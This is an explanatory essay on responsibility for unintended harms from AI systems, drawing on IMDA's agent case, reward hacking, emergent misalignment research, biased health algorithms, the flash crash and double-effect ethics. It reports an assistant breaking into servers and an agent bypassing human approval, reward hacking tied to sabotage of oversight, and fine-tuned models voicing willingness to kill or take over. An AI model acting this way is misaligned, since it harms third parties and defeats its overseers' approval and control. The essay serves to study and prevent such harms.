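# Unintended harm from AI systems built for harmless purposes: what makes it wrong, who answers for it, and how it differs from harm by weapons

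## What is an unintended harm from an AI system?

An unintended harm from an AI system is an injury or loss that the system causes even though nobody who built, sold or used it was aiming at that result. For example, a self-driving car might injure a child who runs into the road, or a robot that helps care-home residents stand up might pull too hard and hurt a man's shoulders. Philosophers and lawyers have long argued about accidents, and most of their concepts apply to these cases. The concepts are harder to apply when an AI system chooses its own actions, because it may operate for a long time between the last human decision and the injury.

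### The midnight booking

*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) offers a useful hypothetical test case. The discussion paper comes from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which had convened a working group of more than twenty lawyers, academics and industry people. In the case, a company, Y, sells a personal assistant that operates a computer much as a person does, by clicking and typing. Y's terms of use allow everyday errands, such as restaurant bookings, and forbid illegal activities. They also warn that the assistant may sometimes take unexpected actions and that the user remains responsible for them.

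A customer, Alice, keeps her name, phone number and card details in a document with a cloud provider, Z, and gives the assistant a secure link to it. With every new task, she tells the assistant to ask her before taking any sensitive or high-impact step. She then tells it to sign her up for a popular class that opens for booking at midnight. At midnight, Z's service is down for maintenance, so the assistant can't open the document. It breaks into Z's servers to get it, although Z had taken industry-standard security precautions. The intrusion causes Z further downtime and financial loss. The assistant also makes other people's documents public, and some of those people later lose money to identity thieves.

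In the story, the assistant's model generates text as it works through the task, including a rationale for the break-in. According to this rationale, the break-in is a high-impact step that would normally require Alice's permission, but Alice is asleep and the class may soon be full. IMDA warns that such text may not accurately record how a model arrived at its output.

The working group also heard about a similar, real case. An AI agent had fixed a bug in a company's software and needed the head of engineering to approve the change before release. He was off work and in another time zone. The agent bypassed the approval step and released the fix.

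### Autonomy and designed purpose

Alice's assistant is *autonomous* in the engineer's sense, meaning that it chooses and carries out steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. Porter (2021), in the philosophy doctoral thesis *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, measures degrees of autonomy along three dimensions: how far the system runs without a person intervening, how far it runs without a person watching, and how far its engineers let it learn the steps instead of writing them out. A lifting robot that works by itself while a carer looks on is high on the first dimension but low on the second. The assistant at midnight is high on all three, at least if nobody at Y is watching either.

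Moral philosophers use "autonomy" to mean the capacity to set one's own aims and direct one's own life. Porter calls machine autonomy purely negative because it means only the absence of direct human control. It implies nothing about whether the machine has purposes of its own or deserves praise or blame.

The *designed purpose* of a system is what its makers built it to achieve. Porter borrows the underlying idea from the philosopher John Searle, who argued that artefacts have functions only because people assign them for their own practical ends. Unlike a screwdriver, which people use themselves, an autonomous system does a task for them. Its designed purpose differs from what a particular user does with it and from what it turns out to do. Y built its assistant to run errands, so breaking into servers was not part of the designed purpose, even though the assistant did so while running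 an errand.

Y's terms of use are decent but not conclusive evidence of its purpose, since a company could write "no illegal activities" into the terms of a product it built solely for illegal activities. Injury can also be part of a system's purpose. An autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further human approval once someone has activated it, does damage when it works as its makers intended.

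### Four states of mind

Harm outside a system's designed purpose can relate to the people behind the system in different ways, depending on what they want or know. For example, the assistant Y releases could later leak the same strangers' data even if one fact about what Y wanted or knew on the day of release were different.

| State of mind | The fact that changes | How Y stands to the leak |
|---|---|---|
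| Intended | Y built the assistant to expose the files of Z's customers, because Z is a competitor | Y seeks the leak, for itself or as a means to something else |
| Foreseen but not intended | Y's tests showed that the assistant breaks into systems and exposes files when it cannot reach a document, and Y released it anyway to meet a launch date | Y expects leaks and does not want them |
| Foreseeable but not foreseen | Y never tested what the assistant does when something blocks it, and a reasonable company would have | Y does not expect the leak but should have seen it as a real possibility |
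| Unforeseeable | Y tested with care, and neither the tests nor anything known about such systems pointed to harm of this kind | No reasonable company in Y's position would have expected it |

Only the first row describes intended harm. In the other three, the harm is incidental, meaning it comes about in pursuit of another aim.

An incident rarely involves just one state of mind, because each person may have a different one about each harm. Suppose Alice had ordered the assistant to break into Z and fetch her document. She would have intended the intrusion as a means of getting the document. But she might only have expected the leak of other people's files, or never thought of it, and Y might have been unable to foresee any of it.

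Foreseeing a harm doesn't require knowing who will suffer it or when. If a company knows how often its system gives wrong answers and accepts that rate, Porter counts the resulting harms as foreseen. This matters for products with millions of users, where a tiny error rate can make some injury almost certain even though each one comes as a surprise.

The second row depends on whether Y foresaw the leak, which is a fact about what people at Y were thinking. The third depends on whether Y should have foreseen it, which has to be judged against a standard, and with a new technology that standard is unsettled. Porter, who writes about harm that people failed to foresee without being negligent, concedes that it is "by no means clear" what one can reasonably expect them to foresee. She gives the makers in her examples the benefit of the doubt, but a court would not have to.

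Foreseeing what a system will do is also different from foreseeing what will result. In one of Porter's invented cases, a study aid gives a seventeen-year-old a detailed account of medical experiments in Nazi concentration camps. Its makers may well have expected detailed answers, but they did not expect the student to suffer weeks of flashbacks. Porter calls this an honest mistake. The lifting robot's makers expected neither the movement nor the injury. The resident had given his cue in an unusual way just as a lawnmower was making a noise outside, and the combination caused the robot to use excessive force. Porter classes this as emergent behaviour, which arises from the interaction of a system's parts with each other and with their surroundings. The midnight break-in is closer to the robot case than to the study aid case, because the surprise begins with what the assistant does.

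So which row does IMDA's original story belong in? The working group did not agree. On one view, hacking a server is an abnormal and disproportionate escalation from a personal assistant's daily errands, so the loss may be too remote for anyone to owe damages. Some members replied that everyone in the business already knows that agents behave in unexpected ways, and that a company which releases one has therefore foreseen the unforeseen. In The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, a column by the chief technology officer of GovTech Singapore, the verdict is flat: nobody could have predicted the break-in. (The column also treats the financial losses as real, which is a slip.)

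That verdict looks too strong. IMDA lists testing the agent for a tendency to take illegal or unsafe actions among the reasonable precautions for a company like Y, and nobody would recommend a test for something that nobody could imagine. But the members' reply, taken literally, would make every harm from an agent foreseeable, because "something will go wrong" doesn't name a kind of harm. Whether the harm was foreseeable depends on how broadly one describes what Y had to foresee, and a leak of personal data is much easier to expect than this particular route to it.

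### Misuse and breakdown

How we judge what happened depends partly on whether the assistant went astray by itself, a user directed it to do harm, or a component failed, though this makes little practical difference to the people whose data leaked. In misuse, a user turns the system to an end that its makers forbid or never meant it to serve, as Alice would have done by ordering the break-in. In a breakdown, a part stops doing what its specification requires. Neither happens in the original story. Alice's instructions were innocent and rather careful, and IMDA concludes that the supplier's software for clicking and typing did not malfunction, since it correctly carried out the actions the agent had selected.

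Unintended harm can be hard to distinguish from misuse because instructions vary in how strongly they invite wrongdoing. An instruction like "get me into that class, whatever it takes" falls between Alice's cautious wording and an outright order to hack. A user who types this hasn't asked for a crime, though she has perhaps invited one. The distinction is even harder to draw for a general-purpose product, because its makers have specified few proper uses. The same harm can also be misuse by a user who intends it and unintended harm by a maker who only foresaw it, or should have foreseen it.

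The idea of a breakdown is hard to apply to systems that learn from data because it depends on a specification. An engineer can find the fault in a valve by comparing it with its drawing, but a system that learns from data has no complete set of instructions to compare it with. *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) calls this underspecification. The model inside Alice's assistant was good at getting hold of the document but bad at obeying her instruction to ask first, and no specification settles which of these decides whether it was broken.

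Porter and colleagues describe a fictional accident at sea that only partly results from breakdown. An operator on shore is steering a crewless cargo ship when the connection fails, and the ship switches to autonomous operation. It is raining hard, and salt covers the camera lenses because of poor maintenance. The engineers had trained the ship's recognition software to cope with poor images, but not images as poor as these, and it fails to identify a crewed vessel in time. The ships collide, and several of the vessel's crew die. The connection and the cameras had broken down, but the recognition software may have been working as well as it ever did.

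### Four questions about one harm

When people ask who is responsible for a leak like this one, they may be asking any of four questions. Was it morally permissible for Y to release the assistant? Does anyone deserve blame? Who must compensate Z and the people whose data leaked? And who must prevent another leak?

Porter and colleagues distinguish four senses in which someone can be responsible for an event, building on a taxonomy by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

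The broadest kind of responsibility is causal responsibility, which requires only that someone was a cause of the outcome, however minor, and does not establish whether they were at fault. The suggested test is whether the person's contribution was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. Alice passes this test because her midnight instruction was part of what led to the leak. Y passes too, as does the maintenance at Z, since events can be causes as well as people.

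The question about prevention concerns role-responsibility, which covers the tasks and duties that go with a position. Legal liability covers compensation and criminal punishment. Moral responsibility is the sense closest to blame, and Porter and colleagues divide it in two. An outcome is *attributable* to a person if it came from their voluntary agency, so that others can fairly ask them for reasons. Resentment and punishment are fitting only if the person is also *accountable*, meaning that they fell short of a moral duty or of the care and respect people owe one another.

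The four senses of responsibility do not include permissibility, because permissibility concerns whether one may do an act, whereas responsibility links a person to something that happened. The closest item in the scheme is the moral duty not to harm others unjustifiably, which Porter and colleagues place under role-responsibility.

The four questions can have different answers in the same case. Under strict liability, which imposes a duty to compensate regardless of fault, Y could owe Z money for a release that was permissible and for which nobody deserves blame. Suppose a supplier deceives Y with a forged safety report that would have fooled any competent reader. Y then releases a product that, given the true facts, no one should release, but Y is blameless. Or suppose Y skips its tests and the product happens to harm nobody. Y deserves blame for taking the risk but has nobody to compensate.

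Preventing the harm can be yet another party's job. IMDA asks whether firms like Z should now guard against agents specifically, for instance with CAPTCHAs. Giving Z that job would not imply that the break-in was Z's fault.

People merge the questions because a single award of damages for negligence may compensate the victim, express a judgement of fault and push other companies to take more care. IMDA lists accountability, compensation and deterrence as separate reasons for imposing liability, and adds a concern about stifling innovation. There is no need to separate these considerations when they all point to the same defendant, but autonomous systems make conflicts between them more common.

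### The conditions for blame

Blame is harder to establish than causation, and most accounts put two conditions on it that go back to Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*.

The control condition requires that the person had a practical chance to act otherwise and so affect the outcome. Someone acting under duress does not meet it, and neither does the ship's remote operator, who could not steer once the connection was lost.

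The knowledge condition requires that the person knew, or should have known, what the act or omission would lead to. Ignorance is therefore an excuse only when it is reasonable, and a company that skipped an obvious test cannot use that excuse.

Porter describes both as excusing conditions. Someone who is capable of bearing responsibility is excused for a particular harm if they fail to meet either condition. A being without that capacity is exempt from responsibility altogether. Porter and colleagues argue that today's AI systems are exempt because they cannot choose to act differently.

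In the midnight case, Alice is asleep. If nobody at Y knows what the assistant is doing, no one meets either condition at the time of the break-in. Someone may have met them earlier, when Y decided what to test or when Alice decided what to hand over. If nobody did, philosophers call the case a responsibility gap, which is a harm that seems to warrant blame even though no person qualifies for it.

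## How does a system built for a harmless purpose come to hurt people?

A system built for a harmless purpose can hurt people because of human decisions such as what to measure, what to reward, which examples to train on, and where to let the system run. In each case in this section, one of those decisions led to harm that nobody wanted, and the software mostly did what its makers had programmed or trained it to do.

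### A poor stand-in for the goal

Makers of a predictive system often can't measure the thing they care about, so they train the system to predict something they can measure, which engineers call the *label*. If the label is a poor measure of the goal for some group of people, the system can predict the label accurately and still treat that group badly.

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm used in American health care. Health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. These programmes are expensive, so health systems used the algorithm to find the patients with the greatest needs. By industry estimates at the time, such tools scored roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

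The researchers studied one large academic hospital's records for 2013 to 2015, covering 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. A score above the 97th percentile put a patient forward for the programme automatically, and a score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider it. The researchers compared the health of Black and White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

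The disparity came from what the algorithm was trained to predict, which was each patient's total medical costs. Race was not an input. The score predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, because they received less care. Obermeyer and colleagues point to practical obstacles such as transport, to lower trust in the health system, and to doctors' biases. An accurate forecast of costs therefore ranks a Black patient below an equally sick White one.

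The researchers simulated the effect on enrolment by swapping healthier White patients just above the cut-off for sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Because the simulation relied on knowing how sick each patient turned out to be, this increase is a better measure of the gap than of what a repair could achieve. When the researchers trained an algorithm to predict chronic conditions, Black patients made up 26.7% of its highest-risk group, compared with 14.1% for a version trained to predict costs. Doctors could depart from the original algorithm's score, but they corrected only a small part of the disparity.

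Choosing to predict costs seemed reasonable because the programmes existed partly to save money and insurance claims record costs well. The maker was also following industry practice, since the Society of Actuaries had judged ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted costs.

Researchers had recognised for at least two decades that the health system spent less on Black patients than on others with the same needs. A later article, *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, suggests that data scientists may not have realised how much unequal access to care would affect a measure based on cost. That may well be true of the individuals involved, but their company could have checked for the bias. After Obermeyer and colleagues contacted it, the company repeated the analysis on its own records of 3,695,943 patients and found the same bias. Changing the label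 to a mixture of predicted health and predicted cost then reduced the bias by 84%.

The check can be done with fewer patients. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* describes a tool that identified the least biased label from a sample of 1,024, though its developers already knew which label to suspect. The harm was foreseeable on this evidence, but it is unknown whether anyone at the company foresaw it.

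### A shortcut to the score

A measure can also fail when a system acts, because its actions can change what its score measures. The health-care algorithm, by contrast, had no influence over the costs it predicted.

In reinforcement learning, engineers let a program try out actions, score the results, and adjust the program so that high-scoring actions become more likely. The adjustment depends only on the score, so the engineers' intentions affect training only where the score captures them. *Reward hacking* occurs when a program gets a high score in a way its makers did not want.

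In the best-known example, which harmed no one, OpenAI researchers trained an agent to play a boat-racing video game called CoastRunners (*Faulty reward functions in the wild*, 2016). The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. The agent steered into a lagoon and turned in circles, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

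The boat can score more by circling than by finishing the course. Suppose that finishing earns 1,000 points from targets, while each circle in the lagoon earns 30 points and takes five seconds. After three minutes of circling, the boat has 1,080 points and can keep going.

DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a case of *reward shaping*, which means giving an agent rewards on the way to a goal because the final outcome alone would be hard to learn from. Shaping can change which strategy is best unless the rewards are "potential-based", which roughly means that an agent loses whatever it gained by approaching the goal if it moves away again. If Φ(s) measures how far along the course position s is, the bonus for moving from s to s′ is Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Ignoring any discount on later rewards, these bonuses add up to zero around a closed loop, so circling would have earned the boat nothing.

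OpenAI's researchers rewarded the game's existing score because they assumed it would reflect the aim of finishing the race. They could hardly have predicted the lagoon strategy. But they knew about this kind of failure, which OpenAI had already discussed at length in a research paper on AI safety, so they had reason to expect that an imperfect score might produce some unwanted strategy.

The harm can be greater when the system writes software. Engineers can score a model's code with automated tests, but code can pass the tests without solving the problem. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) report that reward hacking on real coding tasks went together with increased deception and sabotage of oversight, but they did not find broader malicious behaviour.

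According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), Taylor and colleagues showed in 2025 that training on reward hacking can make a model misbehave well outside its task, although the effect was weak or absent in two fairly small models. How far the misbehavior spreads probably depends on the model and the details of its training.

The same mechanism could explain a case like the midnight booking. If Y had trained Alice's assistant by rewarding completed errands, and had deducted nothing for acting without her permission, then a break-in that secured the class would have counted as a success. Y would never have asked for break-ins, but it would have failed to penalize them. A developer can notice that kind of omission by asking which way of finishing an errand would score highest.

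### Training for one thing changes another

Companies often adapt a finished language model to a particular job by *fine-tuning* it, or training it further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning on narrow examples can change a model more broadly than one would expect.

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security vulnerability. The resulting model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. These included statements that it was willing to kill people and wanted to take over the world, although the training examples contained no such statements. The researchers named this effect *emergent misalignment*.

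The effect was real but appeared in a minority of answers. Schreiber and Goldstein recount that the misalignment rate was 20% on eight questions Betley's team selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions the team had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, which is the better guide to how often the model went wrong.

Two comparisons help narrow down the cause. A model that the team trained on secure code did not become misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the misalignment largely disappeared when the team presented the insecure code as material for a security course. Since the code was nearly identical with and without that framing, the wider change seems to depend on what the examples imply about an assistant that gives users vulnerable code they didn't ask for.

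Wang and colleagues reproduced the result and also got it by training models on bad advice in fields such as health, law and car maintenance. They asked a model trained on incorrect car advice for ways to make money quickly, and its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice led to slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice, so people may miss the problem when they read through the training data.

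Wang and colleagues looked for what had changed inside the models using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into simpler patterns. They labelled one of these patterns a "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them. On this account, a language model has already learned from its training text to write like many kinds of character, and fine-tuning it on examples of bad work shifts it towards the characters who would produce such work.

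The evidence for some version of this account has grown. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that removing a persona-related component from a model's activity throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding the component to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) argues that a shift of character only partly explains the misalignment, and that fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep its characters distinct.

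Replications have made the effect look less general than it first seemed. Schreiber and Goldstein tested twelve openly available models and found it consistently in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They asked one of those two to complete the sentence "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The version trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code described confronting the person with a gun.

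Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the models learned to write insecure code before they became more broadly misaligned. In five of the seven training runs that showed this broader misalignment, stopping early avoided it while preserving at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. They conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable by-product of training for too long. But early stopping helps only a developer who is already testing for misalignment on unrelated questions. They also counted a stopping point as safe if they found no statistically significant difference, so they could have missed a small effect.

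Betley and colleagues deliberately used bad examples in their experiment. A company could do so by accident, for instance by fine-tuning a model on a large collection of programming answers without checking them for security flaws. Wang and colleagues found that a mix of correct and incorrect examples can also cause broad misalignment, depending on the share that are incorrect.

Before Betley's team published, a company in that position could have claimed surprise with some justification, but that would be harder now. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning can predict its alignment scores afterwards. A developer who finds the problem also has a remedy that needs little data, since Wang and colleagues fully suppressed the misalignment from insecure code by fine-tuning on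 200 benign examples.

### Several systems, one result

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered in little more than half an hour. The program that set off the crash followed a fixed rule, and the trouble came from how that rule interacted with other traders' behaviour. The trading algorithms that regulators identified in the crash were not learning systems like those described above.

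*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the account of the two US regulators that investigated, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission. At 2:32 p.m., in an already volatile market, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, to protect shares it already held. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The company had set its program to sell at a target rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

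High-frequency traders, who use computers to buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that they built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts and then, between 2:41 and 2:44, aggressively sold about 2,000 of them while the fund was also selling.

Their trades also counted towards the volume that set the fund's pace. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, so the program's sales target for the next minute is about 900. If fast traders pass contracts back and forth and raise the volume to 50,000, the target becomes 4,500, even though no new long-term buyer has appeared. A rule that looks cautious because it limits the fund to a small share of the market can therefore speed up selling just when the market is least able to absorb it.

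By 2:45:28, buy orders for the E-mini had fallen to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading for five seconds, and prices stabilised when it resumed. Meanwhile the fall had spread to the stock market, partly because some traders were buying the cheap futures and selling the corresponding shares. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Many of these trades came from ordinary investors' orders.

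No component had broken down. "The algorithms operated as programmed," said CFTC commissioner Scott O'Malia, according to the financial news service Opalesque. In a 2014 version of their study, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of everyone else.

The clearest human choice was the fund trader's decision to sell the contracts through a program with no price limit. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* points out that the trader could have sold them as a block, handed the order to a broker or managed the sale personally.

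The exchange had built its safeguard specifically to stop cascades of selling, so it had foreseen events of this type, as had economists, though nobody could have been expected to predict a crash at a quarter to three that afternoon. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a 2008 model by Huang and Wang in which a sudden excess of sell orders overwhelms the traders who normally absorb them, and the market crashes without any bad news.

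The fund had less information than the exchange did. Kirilenko and colleagues calculate that, over the four days they studied, the traders who acted as middlemen never held more than 6,000 contracts between them. That was far too little capacity to absorb a sale of 75,000. But their calculation depended on confidential account records, and a seller could see only anonymous orders and trades.

AI agents can interact in similar ways, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) treats the risks from many AI systems acting together as a separate subject. Suppose ten thousand of Y's customers tell their assistants to book the same class at midnight. The booking site slows down, so each assistant reloads the page, which slows the site further and causes more reloading. Eventually the site crashes for everyone, including people booking by hand. Reloading a slow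 page would not look alarming in a test of a single copy of the assistant.

Y could discover this problem by running many copies together before release. If the assistants came from ten different companies, the problem would be harder to discover, because each company would have to test its product alongside systems that it doesn't control and that may change the following week. Prediction is harder still when a system learns its behavior. Anyone who knew the fund's 9% rule could work out how the program would respond to a jump in volume, but an AI agent may have no comparable rule to consult.

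### What "emergent" leaves open

A result is "emergent" if it comes about through an interaction of parts, whether or not anyone could have expected it. Traffic jams are emergent because no carmaker builds cars to cause them and no single driver can produce one, yet commuters predict them every morning. A harm can also be unforeseeable without being emergent, as when a single faulty component causes a harm that no test available at the time would have revealed.

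A harm can become foreseeable without any change in how it arises. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code presumably had the same effect before Betley and colleagues published their paper on emergent misalignment as it did afterward, but after publication a competent developer could be expected to know about it. So when a company calls a harm emergent, one still has to ask whether anyone had already seen harm of that kind and whether a reasonable test would have revealed it.

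The table's last column mainly concerns the general kind of failure, not the particular incident.

| Mechanism and case | Human choice behind it | Degree of foresight |
|---|---|---|
| Poor stand-in for the goal: the health-care algorithm | The maker trained it to predict costs instead of illness | High. Researchers had known about unequal spending for two decades, and the maker's own records showed the bias |
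| Shortcut to the score: the boat race | The researchers rewarded the game's score and assumed that it reflected the aim of finishing | High for some unwanted strategy, low for the circles in the lagoon |
| Narrow training with wide effects: insecure code | Developers choose the examples, how long to train and whether to test unrelated behaviour | Low before 2025, much higher since, especially for very large models |
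| Interaction between systems: the flash crash | The fund tied its sales to trading volume and set no price limit | Moderate. The exchange had a safeguard against cascades, but the fund could not see how little the middlemen could absorb |

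## Can it be wrong to release a system whose harms nobody intends?

The maker of the health-care algorithm could have found its bias before selling it. Suppose the company had found the bias and sold the algorithm anyway, regretting the effect on Black patients but wanting the business. Most people would call the sale wrong, even though nobody intended the harm. Yet carmakers sell cars knowing that some will kill people, and few of us think they should stop.

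Self-driving taxis help show the difference, because the company that runs them can estimate how many people they will kill. Suppose human drivers would kill 100 people over a certain set of trips in one city, and an automated fleet making the same trips would kill 60. Software and people make different mistakes, so some of those 60 would have survived if humans had been driving.

| | Human drivers would have killed them | Human drivers would have spared them |
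|---|---|---|
| The fleet kills them | 45 | 15 |
| The fleet spares them | 55 | Everyone else |

The fleet saves 55 people and kills 15 who would otherwise have lived. Nobody at the company intends those deaths. May the company launch the fleet?

### Double effect

One old answer depends on what the company intends. Under the *doctrine of double effect*, a person may sometimes cause a serious harm as a side effect of pursuing something good, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to the same good. The idea usually gets traced to Thomas Aquinas, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*. Aquinas held that someone may kill an attacker in self-defence if he means only to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs. In 1949 Joseph Mangan set out four conditions, all of which must hold:

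1. The act itself is good, or at least morally neutral.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. There is a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

The usual example of the doctrine of double effect compares two bomber pilots. One bombs civilians to break the enemy's morale, and the other bombs a military target knowing that just as many civilians nearby will die. Defenders of the doctrine condemn the first pilot's act and allow the second's, provided the civilian deaths are not out of proportion to the military gain.

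Philippa Foot explained the appeal of the doctrine of double effect in a 1967 essay on abortion, which introduced the example of a runaway tram. Most of us would let the driver steer the tram away from five people and towards one. We would not let a judge frame and execute an innocent man to stop a mob from killing five hostages, although the numbers are the same. The judge's plan works only if the innocent man dies, whereas the driver would still save the five if the man on the other track escaped.

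Warren Quinn offered a deeper reason in 1989, arguing that someone who harms you as a means treats you as if you were there for him to use. Someone who harms you as a side effect may care too little about your safety, but his plan doesn't depend on your being involved. Quinn thought that harming someone as a means needs a larger benefit to justify it than harming them as a side effect, but that it isn't always wrong.

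The taxi company easily meets the first three conditions. Driving people around is a good thing to do. The company wants fares and satisfied passengers, and a pedestrian's death does not help any passenger reach the airport. The business would do even better if nobody were hurt.

Under the fourth condition, cutting deaths from 100 to 60 looks like a serious enough reason to accept the 15, but launching a month ahead of a competitor does not. Most plausible versions of the doctrine also require people to look for less harmful ways to get the same benefit. Michael Walzer, writing about war, argued that they must accept some loss or danger to themselves to reduce the harm. So if an extra sensor would bring the 60 deaths down to 50, and the company left it out to save a little money, it could not defend the ten additional deaths by saying it never wanted them.

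The doctrine of double effect never excuses a harm merely because nobody intended it, though people often use it as if it did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a doctor who treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine. He intends only to relieve the pain, but he has still done something terrible. In Foot's example, some merchants sell cooking oil that they know to be poisonous, and some unemployed gravediggers hand out the same oil to create work for themselves. Only the gravediggers need anyone to die, but Foot called both groups murderers and said that a believer in double effect could agree.

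The doctrine also doesn't help a company that never thought about the harm. It concerns harm that someone foresees, and its fourth condition requires a good enough reason to accept that harm. If Y never tested what its assistant does when something blocks it, nobody at Y weighed the leak of strangers' files against anything. Although Y didn't intend the leak, it can't claim to have had a proportionate reason for allowing it. Whether Y should have foreseen the leak is a question of negligence.

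### Why should intentions matter?

Judith Jarvis Thomson thought that the doctrine of double effect was wrong to judge an act by the agent's intentions. She imagined a pilot asking whether he may bomb a munitions factory that stands near a children's hospital. She argued that it would be bizarre to reply that it depends on what he would intend as he dropped the bombs. He needs to know about the factory, the hospital and the likely deaths. T. M. Scanlon developed the objection in *Moral Dimensions* (2008). On his view, a bad intention shows a flaw in how someone decided, but it doesn't make an otherwise permissible act impermissible.

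The same objection applies to companies. Suppose two companies launch identical taxi fleets in identical cities, and each fleet will kill the same number of people. One director regrets the deaths. The other secretly hopes they will frighten cyclists off the roads so that his taxis can run faster. He intends the deaths as a means to an end, so he fails the second and third conditions. But it's hard to see why only the first company may launch its fleet when both fleets will do the same harm.

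A defender can reply that intentions affect what people do next. If the cyclists turn out to be safe, the second director has a reason to change the software and the first doesn't. That's a good reason to watch the second director closely. But Scanlon can accept this, since a bad intention then matters as evidence of future danger, and it is the danger that makes the launch wrong. Quinn's reply is better. He argues that the people harmed have a complaint about being used, which the numbers don't measure. Philosophers still dispute whether this complaint makes the launch itself wrong or only counts against the director. Judging a company by its intentions is also difficult in practice, because its directors may have different intentions, or none that anyone wrote down.

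A second objection is that people can redraw the line between a means and a side effect to suit themselves. Philosophers call this the *problem of closeness*. Suppose a taxi's brakes fail as it heads towards a crowd, and its software steers it into the back of a small car, which stops it. The programmers used the small car as a brake, so the crash was their means of saving the crowd. But they could answer that they needed only the car's weight, and that the injury to its driver was a regrettable side effect. Foot considered a similar excuse in a case where cave explorers blow up a fat man stuck in the only exit. She thought it ridiculous for them to claim that they had only wanted him in pieces, not dead.

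Quinn's solution was to ask whether the victim came to harm at least partly because someone deliberately involved her in a plan that worked through her involvement, instead of whether someone intended the injury itself. This test covers the driver of the small car, however the programmers describe their aim. It also covers two cases the doctrine was supposed to allow: a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to shield his friends, and a surgeon whose risky operation fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this against the claim that double effect explains why such acts are permissible.

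On Quinn's version, an AI company would need a stronger justification for endangering people if its plan depends on their presence. A taxi service would run better on empty streets, so the pedestrians it endangers play no part in its plan. But suppose a company releases unfinished cars early to collect data on near misses with pedestrians. That plan depends on the pedestrians being there. If one of them dies, her death is still an accident, but the company had deliberately involved her in its experiment.

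Some psychological evidence also suggests that people decide whether a harm was intended or a side effect after they have judged the act. Experiments by Joshua Knobe found that we are more likely to say someone brought about a result intentionally when we disapprove of it. Suppose a bystander diverts a runaway trolley onto a workman to spare a rare wildflower. Many of us would say that he meant to kill the man. When a bystander diverts it onto one workman to save five, we call the death a side effect, although it comes about in the same way. If our moral judgment already shapes how we describe a harm, that description can't do much to support the judgment.

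None of this changes the answer for the ordinary taxi fleet. A system built for a harmless purpose will nearly always pass the first three conditions, because its makers have no use for the injuries. Whether releasing it is permissible then depends on whether there is a proportionate reason to allow them. Critics of double effect, such as Nancy Davis and Alison McIntyre, complain that this condition is vague and that all the justification comes from the principles used to fill it in. The complaint seems fair for products that fail by accident, and those principles have to deal with risk, since the company knows only how likely injuries are when it launches the product.

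### The smallest expected number of deaths

The simplest principle is to choose the option with the lowest expected harm, which is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. The expected harm is 60 deaths for the fleet and 100 for human drivers, so under this principle the company may launch the fleet, and ought to unless it has an even safer option.

On this test, the 55 people saved outweigh the 15 who die. It makes no difference that the 15 would otherwise have lived, since each of the 55 will live only because of the fleet, and every life counts equally.

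The test also applies to delay. Suppose human drivers would kill 100 people a year on these trips and the current fleet would kill 60, but six more months of testing would reduce the fleet's figure to 50. Human drivers would keep driving during those six months, so 20 more people would die than if the company released the fleet now. The better fleet would then save ten more lives a year than the current one, making up for those deaths after two years. But if the company could improve the fleet just as quickly with its cars already on the road, the delay would lead to 20 more deaths and save no one.

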